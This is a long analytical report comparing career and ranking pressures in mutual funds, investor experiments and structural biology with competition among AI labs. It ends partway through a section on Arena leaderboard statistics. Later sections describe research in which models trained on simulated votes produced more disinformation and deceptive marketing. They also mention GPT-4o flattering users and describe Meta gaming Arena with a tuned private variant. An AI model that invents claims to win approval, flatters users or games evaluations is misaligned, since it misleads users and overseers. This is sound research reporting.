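The best-known evidence on career risk comes from Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999). They followed 453 managers who had sole charge of a US growth fund, or a growth and income fund, at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if, a year later, he no longer ran the fund and either managed less money elsewhere or no longer appeared in the database of Morningstar, a fund research company. This happened in 204 of 1,320 cases (15.5%). Some probably left by choice. But of the 98 who no longer appeared in the database, only four were over 60, and as a group they had worse returns than the managers who moved to other funds.

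Managers with poor returns were more likely to lose their jobs, especially if they were young. A manager of average age, about 44, whose returns were 10 percentage points below average was about 7 points more likely to lose the job. A manager ten years younger with the same shortfall was 14 points more likely to lose it.

Young managers also had little to gain from a big success. Among those under 45, each point of risk-adjusted return below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, but each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. At those rates, a bet equally likely to gain or lose 10 points raises a young manager's chance of termination by about 7 points on average. For older managers, the effects of returns above and below the market did not differ significantly in size.

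This gives managers a reason to avoid risk, but not necessarily to imitate each other, so Chevalier and Ellison also compared each fund's split across ten industry sectors with the average for funds of the same type. A 35-year-old who trailed the market with an unusual mix of sectors (one standard deviation further from the average) was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be out of the job than one who did equally badly with an ordinary mix. For a 45-year-old, the difference was 2.7 percentage points. This is close to what the Scharfstein–Stein theory of reputation predicts, since managers' careers suffered more when they were wrong alone than when others were wrong too.

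Even when a 35-year-old manager's unusual mix of investments beat the market, the estimated probability of termination was 2 percentage points higher, though that result could easily be due to chance. Promotions partly made up for this, as the same manager was 1.9 percentage points more likely to move to a job managing more money. That is a large effect, given that only 2.8% of managers did so in a typical year.

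Younger managers held more conventional portfolios. The sector mix of a manager ten years younger than average was about 11% closer to the typical fund's, and younger managers also took less risk unrelated to the overall market. These differences are modest. Age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only 8% of the variation in how unusual a fund's sector mix was.

A fund company may penalise a manager for an unusual portfolio even if it doesn't doubt the manager's skill. A company that sells a "growth fund" has more or less promised its clients a certain kind of stock, and it may dismiss a manager who breaks that promise. Chevalier and Ellison's example is Jeffrey Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In 1995, newspapers criticised him for holding so many technology stocks, although Magellan beat 80% of growth funds that year. In 1996 he moved heavily into cash and bonds, trailed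 the market by six points and left.

Magellan seems to have hugged its index under Vinik's successor, Robert Stansky. Petajisto shows that the fund's Active Share fell by more than 30 points, reaching 40% within two years and later settling at about 34%. Over roughly ten years, the fund trailed the S&P 500 by about 1% a year, about the same as its fees. Stansky denied that he was a closet indexer. Fidelity replaced him in October 2005 with Harry Lange, who was known for bold choices, and by December the fund's Active Share had risen from under 40% to 66%.

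The age pattern reverses in later data. Chung's (2017) Emory University doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, compared managers of US stock funds before and after 2000, using data from 1992 to 2014. The yearly chance of termination, on a somewhat different definition, doubled from 7% to 14%. Experienced managers' jobs also came to depend much more on their results. After 2000, a 1% drop in risk-adjusted return raised the chance of termination by 3.3% for experienced managers and by 0.56% for inexperienced ones. Younger managers went from taking less risk than older ones to taking more. Their monthly tracking error was 0.23 percentage points higher, compared with an average of a little over 1%.

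This makes it less likely that Chevalier and Ellison simply found young people to be timid or unconfident. Managers seem to have become more cautious when they had more reason to fear for their jobs, whatever their age. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, though. Chung's tracking error measures departures from broad market movements, so a fall in it shows that older managers became more cautious, but not that their portfolios became more like other funds'.

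### How common closet indexing is

Most researchers count an active fund as a closet indexer if its Active Share is below 60%. That cutoff is a theoretical minimum of 50% plus ten points added by judgement. An index's return is the average of its stocks' returns, weighted by size, so roughly half of the index by value will do better than the index and half will do worse. A manager who holds only stocks that she expects to beat the index should therefore overlap with it by no more than half, which means an Active Share of at least 50%.

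Petajisto found that closet indexers held about a third of US stock fund assets at the end of 2009. In *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?* (2016), Cremers and Curtis found that the share was just over 12% five years later. Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues found a share of about 20% across 32 countries in *Indexing and Active Fund Management* (2015).

| Estimate | Funds included | Year | Share of assets with closet indexers |
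|---|---|---|---|
| Cremers and Curtis | US, active only | 2004 | about 30% |
| Petajisto | US, active and index funds | 2009 | about 33% |
| Cremers and colleagues | 32 countries, active and index funds | 2010 | about 20% |
| Cremers and Curtis | US, active only | 2014 | 12% |

Some of the fall in the US was real, but it was less dramatic than it looks. Cremers and Curtis found that nearly all the assets that left the group below 60% moved to the group between 60% and 70%. A fund that goes from 58% to 62% no longer counts as a closet indexer, though its clients would hardly notice the change.

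The two estimates are also shares of different totals. Index funds held about a fifth of the assets in Petajisto's sample, so closet indexers held around 40% of the actively managed money. Counting only active funds, as Cremers and Curtis did, therefore widens the gap between the estimates.

The choice of index matters too. Petajisto used the index named in each fund's prospectus where he could. Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues used one assigned by Lipper, a data company, and worked out its weights from the holdings of index funds. *The Mutual Fund Industry Worldwide* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, estimated that closet indexers had about 30% of assets outside the United States, twice the American level. That implies about 15% for the US in 2010, less than half of Petajisto's figure for 2009. Markets can't have changed that much in a year, so most of the gap must come from differences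 in the methods and the samples of funds.

A few very large funds can also affect the total. At the end of 2009, Growth Fund of America, then the biggest stock fund in the country, had over $140 billion and an Active Share of 54%. Its owner divides the money among ten managers who choose stocks independently. Each manager's picks might differ a lot from the index, but if one buys what another avoids, the combined portfolio could still look like it. A fund can therefore resemble its index, and have a low Active Share, without anyone having set out to copy it.

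Petajisto's figures over time give a little more evidence about motive. Closet indexing peaked between 1999 and 2002, declined until 2006 and rose again from 2007. Active Share tended to be low after volatile markets and after several years of poor returns. He suggests that trailing the index is especially painful when clients are already losing money, which fits career risk fairly well. He also suggests that the first peak began partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, started requiring every fund in 1998 to name an index in its prospectus. If he is right, making the comparison more visible led managers to stay closer to the index, which is consistent with the claim about leaderboards. But the late 1990s were also unusually volatile, and he doesn't separate the two causes.

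Cremers and Curtis are more cautious about motive and say the reasons for closet indexing are a matter of speculation. Fear of losing clients is one of several they consider. Copying the index also saves money on research, and a fund with billions to invest may struggle to find enough good ideas. A large fund also has reason to play safe because it earns a percentage of the money it manages and has more to lose if many clients leave than to gain from new ones.

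### What clients pay for it

Petajisto compared funds' returns with those of their indices from 1990 to 2009. Before costs, the stocks held by closet indexers beat their indices by 0.44% a year, a margin that could be luck. After costs, closet indexers trailed their indices by 0.91% a year and the average active fund trailed by 0.41%. The funds with the highest Active Share, excluding the most volatile, beat their indices by 1.26% after costs.

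The fee looks worse when set against the part of the fund that the manager actually chooses. Cremers and Curtis call this the Active Fee:

$$\text{Active Fee} = \frac{\text{total fee} - (1 - \text{Active Share}) \times \text{index fund fee}}{\text{Active Share}}$$

At the end of 2001, Magellan charged 0.75% and had an Active Share of 34%, meaning that about a third of its portfolio differed from the index. An index fund charged 0.13%. Magellan's Active Fee was therefore (0.75 − 0.66 × 0.13) / 0.34, or 1.95%. The part of the portfolio that differed had to beat the index by nearly 2% a year for clients to do better than in an index fund.

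Clients did worst in funds with very low Active Share and very high fees, which trailed their indices by 1.84% a year. Cremers and Curtis calculate that someone who saved $500 a month in such a fund for 30 years, while the index returned 6% a year, would end up with about $358,000 instead of $505,000.

The most serious objection to this research, made by Andrea Frazzini, Jacques Friedman and Lukasz Pomorski of the investment firm AQR in *Deactivating Active Share*, is that Active Share may partly reflect which index a fund uses. Funds that invest in small companies nearly always have a high Active Share, because their indices contain many stocks, none with a large weight. If small-company funds beat their indices by 1% in some period while large-company funds trail theirs by 1%, funds with a high Active Share will look two percentage points better, even if Active Share makes no difference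 within either group. Frazzini and his colleagues used the same data as Cremers and Petajisto and found that, among funds with the same index, a high Active Share went with worse results about as often as with better ones.

Petajisto had already partly dealt with this. When he ranked large-, mid- and small-company funds separately, the most active stock pickers' lead over their indices shrank from 1.26% to 0.89% a year. They still beat the closet indexers by a statistically significant margin, and dividing the funds into nine styles gave similar results. That suggests the choice of index explains only part of the original finding. However, Frazzini and his coauthors used a stricter test, comparing funds within each individual index.

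Cremers still defends the measure, though he now claims less for it. According to the summaries of his papers in University of Notre Dame's *Academic Research*, a high Active Share goes with good results only among managers who hold their stocks for more than two years on average. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cremers helped invent the measure and AQR sells funds, including one that Cremers and Curtis used as a case study of low Active Share.

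A fund that holds nearly the same stocks as the index will earn nearly the same return before fees, so its clients will trail the index by roughly the fee. This is true of closet indexers whichever side is right about the bold managers. Whether Active Share predicts performance is disputed, but it directly measures how close managers stay to an index, which is the question here.

The choice of index can still distort that measurement. Cremers and Curtis cite Berk Sensoy's finding that more than a third of active US stock funds name an index that may not be the best match for what they hold. Clients nevertheless put more money into funds that beat these indices. A fund can therefore improve its apparent performance and attract money through its choice of index, without copying anyone or picking better stocks.

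### Do losing funds gamble?

The theory also predicts that managers who are behind will take more risk if rewards are concentrated at the top. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using monthly returns for 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each calendar year as a tournament, since newspapers and clients compare funds on annual returns. Partway through the year, they divided the funds into winners and losers and compared each fund's volatility before and after that point. The losers tended to increase their volatility more than the winners did. The effect grew stronger over the years, as the industry expanded and clients paid more attention to performance.

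Jeffrey Busse challenged this in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001). He found the same pattern as Brown and his coauthors when he used monthly returns, but it disappeared when he used daily returns, which give over a hundred observations for each half of the year instead of about six.

Busse traced the difference to a bias in the monthly figures. A fund's returns on successive days are slightly correlated, partly because some stocks react to news a day late. If each day's return tends to repeat a fifth of the previous day's, monthly returns will vary about 20% more than if the days were unrelated, even if daily returns vary no more. This correlation can change during a year and differ between types of fund, so monthly data can show a rise in risk that no manager chose. Daily data are better evidence here, and they give little support to the idea that funds trailing at mid-year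 take more risk.

Chung instead looked at what happened when the reward for a top finish shrank. Before 2000, a fund in the top fifth could expect its assets to grow by an extra 2.2% for each percentile it moved up in the annual rankings. After 2000, the figure was 1.3%. Funds in the bottom fifth also began to lose about 0.4% of their assets for each percentile lower they ranked. Both changes should lead managers to take less risk, and average tracking error did fall by about 30%. But a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as calmer markets or larger funds.

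Overall, the fund data support the prediction about copying better than the one about gambling. This may be because clients and employers punish poor results, so even a fund well behind the leaders has reason to avoid doing worse.

### When copying becomes cheap

Index funds openly offer what closet indexers sell, but for lower fees. Their spread could have pushed active managers closer to the index or further from it. A manager whose clients can easily switch to an index fund has more reason to offer something different. But those clients also have a constant reminder of how the index is doing, so the manager may be more afraid of trailing it.

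Cremers and colleagues found that the first effect was stronger. In their data on 32 countries from 2002 to 2010, active funds had a higher Active Share and charged less where index funds were cheap. Where index funds cost half a percentage point less, active funds charged 0.16 points less. The effect on holdings was small, with average Active Share 1.5 points higher where index funds cost about half a point less. The index funds' share of the market also mattered, but only when the researchers grouped funds by the country where they were sold rather than where they were legally based.

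Clients seem to have approved of managers who differed from the index. Funds with a higher Active Share attracted more new money, even among those with the worst recent returns. Chevalier and Ellison, by contrast, found that employers were more likely to part with managers whose portfolios were unusual. The results may conflict because the two studies cover different decades and measure difference in different ways. Fund companies and their clients may also want different things, in which case it matters a good deal who judges the manager.

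Cheap index funds and active funds that differ more from their indices might appear in the same countries because better-informed investors there demand both. To address this, Cremers and colleagues used pension reforms. During the study period, many of the countries passed laws that moved workers from state pensions into individual accounts, often with at least one index fund as an option. The countries acted in different years, for reasons that probably had little to do with their fund industries. The researchers compared the change in active funds after each law with the change over the same time in countries that had not passed one that year. After a reform, active funds differed more from their indices and charged lower fees.

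CFA Institute's *Indexing and Active Fund Management* (2017) explains that a pension reform counts as a natural experiment if it changes the use of index funds and everything else stays the same. That condition is hard to meet, because a pension reform also brings in new savers and new money, and often new rules for every fund. The test makes it much less likely that the link is a coincidence, but it can't show that index funds were the only cause.

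The nearest equivalent in AI might be a free open-weight model almost as good as the paid ones. A lab with a similar model would struggle to charge for it, and would have to cut its price or offer something different. If AI labs react as active funds did, easy imitation could make paid models more varied.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

The evidence on careers probably applies best to AI labs. Chevalier and Ellison studied employees whose bosses could see both their results and their methods, and who were punished more for failing in an unusual way. A research director at an AI lab is in a similar position. If her expensive new design fails, the lab's executives can see that rivals chose something safer. To find out whether they penalize her for it, we would need records of which research directors lost their jobs and what they had tried.

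The comparison is weaker for copying, because a lab can't buy a leaderboard position the way a fund can buy an index. Magellan's Active Share changed by more than 25 points in three months, but a lab that follows a rival's published method still has to train a new model, which takes months and can fail.

Copying also protects a fund better than it protects a lab. A fund that holds the index automatically rises with it and can never fall far behind, whereas a lab that reproduces the leading model of six months ago may still be behind its rivals.

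Copying by a lab can still serve its customers better than closet indexing serves a fund's clients, who pay for skill and get none. If the lab copies a good method, its customers get a better model.

Copying is also harder to measure among labs than among funds, because labs publish nothing as complete as a fund's list of holdings. Outsiders mostly have to judge resemblance from how the finished models behave.

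For safety, the most important difference is who bears the loss. When a closet indexer underperforms, the loss falls on clients who chose the fund and can leave it, and Cremers and Curtis can calculate that loss from fees and returns. An unsafe AI model can harm people who never used it, such as victims of a cyberattack it helped carry out. These people can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere, and unless the law makes the lab pay, their losses don't show up in the lab's financial results.

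## Experiments on ranked people and models, and a comparison from science

In records of real funds, it is hard to separate the effect of a manager's wish to rank well from the effects of her pay and her fear of losing clients. Experimenters can isolate the effect of ranking by showing a ranking to some people, hiding it from others and keeping everything else the same.

### Investors who see a league table

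Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the main experiment, 252 professionals each started with €90 and made eight investment decisions. Each time, they divided their money between a safe asset that paid 1.5% and a risky one that paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow at the safe rate to put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. Each professional had a one in five chance of receiving their winnings in cash.

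Each group of six players faced one of three conditions. In the baseline, players saw only their own results. In the ranking condition, they also saw an anonymous table after each round showing everyone's wealth and their own rank, though rank did not affect pay. In the tournament condition, they saw the same table, but the bottom three earned nothing and the top three divided the group's total wealth, with half going to the winner, a third to the runner-up and a sixth to third place.

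Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see the table, even though a better rank earned them nothing. In an earlier draft by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), based on 204 professionals, those in first place put about 95% of their wealth into the risky asset whether or not they saw a table. Those in the bottom three places put in 116% to 120% if they saw it, about 30 percentage points more than those in the same places who didn't. Paying professionals by rank added little to this effect. Students who were behind took more risk only when rank determined their pay.

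The draft also found that the table raised professionals' average risk-taking by about 19 points, but this didn't hold up in a larger sample of professionals. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) put the average at 97% without the table and 104% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of being behind remained, with each place lower in the table associated with about 5 points more in the risky asset, or 25 points between first and last.

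A player who moves from 95% to 120% in the risky asset raises the standard deviation of each round's return from 15% to 19%, but also raises the average return from 3.5% to 4.0%, so this behaviour was not reckless.

### Gambling with other people's money

*Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) describes a later experiment with 805 American finance professionals. Ranks were assigned at random, so being behind could not reflect earlier losses or a taste for risk. The player in first place started with $54, and each place below had $4.50 less. Everyone chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The gamble was also worth $2.25 on average, so its extra risk brought no extra return, but only the gamble could lift a player past the starting wealth of the person above.

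Three-quarters of the professionals made this choice for real clients, who had put up their own money and would bear any loss. The table shows how many chose the gamble, calculated from Kirchler and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Whose money, and how the professional was paid | Top three places | Bottom three places |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 50% | 62% |
| A client's, with the professional paid according to the result | 50% | 60% |
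| The same, with a reminder that the client could lose money | 56% | 64% |
| A client's, with the reminder and a fixed fee of $45 | 61% | 60% |

Professionals who were behind took more risk with clients' money, much as they did with their own. A fixed fee seemed to remove the effect of rank, but mainly because those who were ahead took more risk. The difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance, and Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence on fixed fees tentative.

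These rankings were anonymous, whereas a leaderboard names everyone. In *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021) repeated the eight-round game but told some groups that they would publicly name the winner, or the loser, at the end. This had no clear effect on the 330 professionals, but it did affect the 864 students. According to the 2019 version of the paper, students put about 78% of their wealth into the risky asset when they saw only a private table, about 90% when they also knew that the loser would be named, and 104% when they knew that the winner would be. With public naming, students who were behind took more risk than those in front, as the professionals had done even without it.

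Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024), in *Skill, effort, luck*, found that rank affected risk-taking most when people's ranks depended on skill or effort. In those cases, people in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than people in first.

These results support the second step of the claim, that people change what they do in response to rank. Players who were behind took more risks, as tournament theory predicts. But the experiments don't test herding, because players saw one another's wealth and not one another's choices, so they had nothing to copy. Players also couldn't lose a job over a bad result. That may be why those who were behind gambled here, while daily data on real funds show little sign of it.

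### Models trained to win votes

Rankings can also affect an AI model directly, if a lab trains it on the votes that determine its rank. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to a model's honesty. They took two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and had them write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing in each task. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

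For the sales task, the training went like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers with different biographies. Each "customer" commented on both pitches and chose one.
3. El and Zou kept the pitch that most of the customers chose and trained the model to make it more likely.

In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which contain some information about why a pitch won. Training then minimises

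$$-\log \Pr(\text{winning pitch}) - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \Pr(\text{comment}_i)$$

The first version uses only the first term.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original for the simulated audience's approval, so a win rate of 50% would mean that training had given it no advantage. To detect misbehaviour, they asked the larger GPT-4o a fixed question about each text. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained any numbers missing from the source. For example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model's post said 80. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 88.

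The paper's summary reports each gain alongside an increase in harmful behaviour: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and 7.5% more engagement on social media with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. The social media figures all describe the same trained model, but the sales figures come from two versions of the training and the election figures from two models. The table pairs some results that do come from the same trained model.

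| Task | Model | Training | Win rate against original | Type of misbehaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Votes and comments | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | Votes only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Elections | Llama | Votes and comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | Votes only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
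| Social media | Qwen | Votes and comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Votes and comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The strongest result is Qwen's on social media. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and it flagged 16 to 18 of the 1,024 posts before training and 48 to 50 after. The evidence for the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker. The detector flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the original Llama's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole increase comes from one run.

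Success and misbehaviour didn't always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without winning more often, while Llama's posts won more often and contained fewer invented numbers. Overall, misbehaviour rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training and type of misbehaviour. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated judges described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates improved at least as much on average as in the first experiment, but misbehaviour rose in only 13 of 20 cases.

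The gains in persuasion carried over to real people. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. This doesn't show that people preferred the deceptive pitches, which were a small minority.

A lab that tunes its models on users' votes can end up rewarding invented details as well as better answers, and telling the model to be truthful may not prevent this. Arena's voters often can't check what they read. Something similar happened in 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users.

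The experiment doesn't establish that competition between labs makes models dishonest. Each model was trained on comparisons between its own drafts, so a monopolist that trained a model to attract clicks could get the same result. The training also had no other objective, whereas a lab can combine votes with training that penalises false claims. El and Zou add that real users may know enough to punish made-up claims that the simulated judges missed.

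A lab can also set an absolute safety standard by forbidding some kinds of tuning. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini itself, OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two.

### Scientists racing to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) studied how racing affects work that takes months or years. They looked at structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get more credit if they publish first. The study was observational, but it included a comparison group of scientists who cared less about being first.

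In Hill and Stein's mathematical model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project, *m*, so as to maximise

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\left[\pi\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\theta_2\right]$$

Here *P* is the project's potential importance and *Q* is the quality of the work, which improves with time. The chance of finishing first is π, the shares of credit for first and second place are θ₁ and θ₂, and *r* measures impatience.

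Suppose six more months of work would raise a project's quality from 70% to 90% of the best possible. A scientist who has no rival and isn't impatient would wait. But suppose she has a rival, second place earns half the credit, and waiting cuts her chance of finishing first from 80% to 30%. Publishing now is worth 0.70 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63, and waiting is worth 0.90 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.585, so she publishes now. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most important work least carefully.

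Hill and Stein tested this on 20,435 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, keeping only the first structure of each protein. They needed three measures:

- **Potential** is the number of citations they would expect, predicted from what scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.
- **Competition** means that a second team had already submitted a nearly identical protein when the archive released the first team's.
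- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the proposed structure and data held back for checking, and the number of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or verifies all of these, so scientists can't inflate them.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential projects involved a race, and the rate for high-potential projects was about 4 percentage points higher. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a project, but they finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

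The difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. Human proteins attract more competition and were slightly simpler than others on average, yet the work on them was over 0.2 standard deviations worse. The gap also appeared when the same lead scientist worked on both kinds of project, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it.

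The comparison group came from structural genomics centres, whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. On low-potential proteins, the two groups' work was about equally good. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but fell further among the scientists competing to publish. The difference between the two declines was 0.4 standard deviations, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative because the centres may also have cared somewhat about priority.

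The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed, because Hill and Stein could measure only the time from X-raying a crystal to submitting its structure. That period includes writing the paper but leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest. The genomics centres took over a year less on average, largely because they often wrote no paper. Their work was at least as good, so a short project is not necessarily rushed.

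Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.9 billion and $5.5 billion since 1971, assuming $100,000 per structure. An AI lab can often fix a faulty model too, but the fix doesn't undo harm the model has already caused.

These results offer some support for the idea that competition reduces care, though accuracy in biology is only a rough stand-in for safety in AI. They don't support the idea that teams imitate each other, since two teams may choose the same protein because each can see that it is important.

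### What carries over to a large lab

None of these studies observed an organisation of thousands of people. The investors in Kirchler and colleagues' experiments decided alone, within minutes, for payments that averaged around €50 in the eight-round game. In a frontier lab, a risky training run can take months and needs the agreement of several people, some of whom may care little about rank. They might restrain or encourage a research director who wants to take the risk.

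AI researchers may also care less about rank than investors do. In a survey of 1,349 people, Kirchler and colleagues found that finance professionals cared about outperforming others almost as much as professional athletes did, and more than academics or the general public. Many AI researchers have an academic background, so a private ranking might not affect them much, though a public ranking still might, as it affected the students.

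El and Zou's result probably depends least on the size of the organisation, because the pressure comes from the training itself. Training on votes rewards the same invented claims whether two researchers or two thousand run it. A large lab does have the resources to check for the problem. El and Zou's main experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single high-end chip, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models. The harder decision is what to do if the check shows that the more honest version of the model wins fewer votes.

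Hill and Stein's scientists resemble a lab's staff more closely, since they worked in teams on long projects that affected their careers. But a typical structure had only about five authors, and the people who decided when it was good enough were often those who would get the credit. A large lab can give its safety testing to staff who gain nothing from an early release, but that helps only if those staff have the authority to delay the release.

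## How labs have gamed leaderboards

In April 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick quickly took second place on Arena, then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Arena voters compared with other models differed from the one people could download. In its announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Meta had optimised this version "for conversationality", according to Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

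Meta said that it routinely experimented with different versions and had tuned this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena disagreed with Meta's reading of its policy and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmark tests.

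When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found a startup, he told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit," in an interview covered by The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving on poor terms, but his account fits what outsiders had already found.

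This is good evidence that at least one large lab made a deliberate effort to gain rank. It isn't evidence of copying, because Meta adapted its model to Arena's voters, not to a rival's model.

### Testing in private

The experimental Maverick seems to have been one of many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found 27 unreleased models on Arena in March 2025 that appeared to be Meta's. It also found ten from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. It counted another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate image leaderboard.

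Arena hides the names of such models, so Singh and colleagues asked each one who had made it. If its answers consistently named the same company, they attributed the model to that company. They acknowledge that this method can misattribute models, so the figure of 27 is an estimate.

Private testing lets a lab enter several variants of a model under codenames, compare their scores and release the one it prefers without disclosing the other scores. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older than their data. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. Developing a frontier model takes longer than a week, so Google probably had several variants ready. If so, labs may have been timing entries to retake the lead, which would mean they were responding to rivals but not imitating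 them.

The study drew on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work for Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose own models compete on Arena. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Arena also has a financial interest, since it sells evaluations to labs.

### Who gets the data

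Each time a model takes part in a contest, its developer can see what the visitor asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of the best models. It also objects that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and puts the true share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

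The data is useful partly because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A lab that trains on one month's requests has therefore already seen some of the next month's.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. Each version then answered 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, a fixed test built from Arena visitors' prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

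| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain that the study is best known for. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard differs from Arena, since it has only 500 requests and uses an AI model as judge. The objection to the number is fair, though Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings closely match Arena's. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena's data would help a lab on Arena, but it doesn't show how many labs have done so.

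The training made the model much better at scoring well with the judge but very slightly worse at answering MMLU exam questions, which suggests that the gain was specific to Arena-like requests.

Some of the unfairness came from how Arena ran the leaderboard. It had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score can become outdated because visitors' requests change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model that is good at Russian, for example, keeps a score from when few visitors wrote in Russian.

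### Why many entries pay

A model's score on Arena is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. If a lab enters the same model several times, each copy gets its own luck, and the lab can keep the best result. With *M* identical copies, the highest score is on average

$$\text{true score} + \sigma\, d_M$$

where σ is the standard error, the typical size of the luck in one score, and *d* grows slowly with the number of copies. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, if luck follows a bell curve.

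| Identical copies | Average gain with a standard error of 5 points | With a standard error of 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 24.7 |

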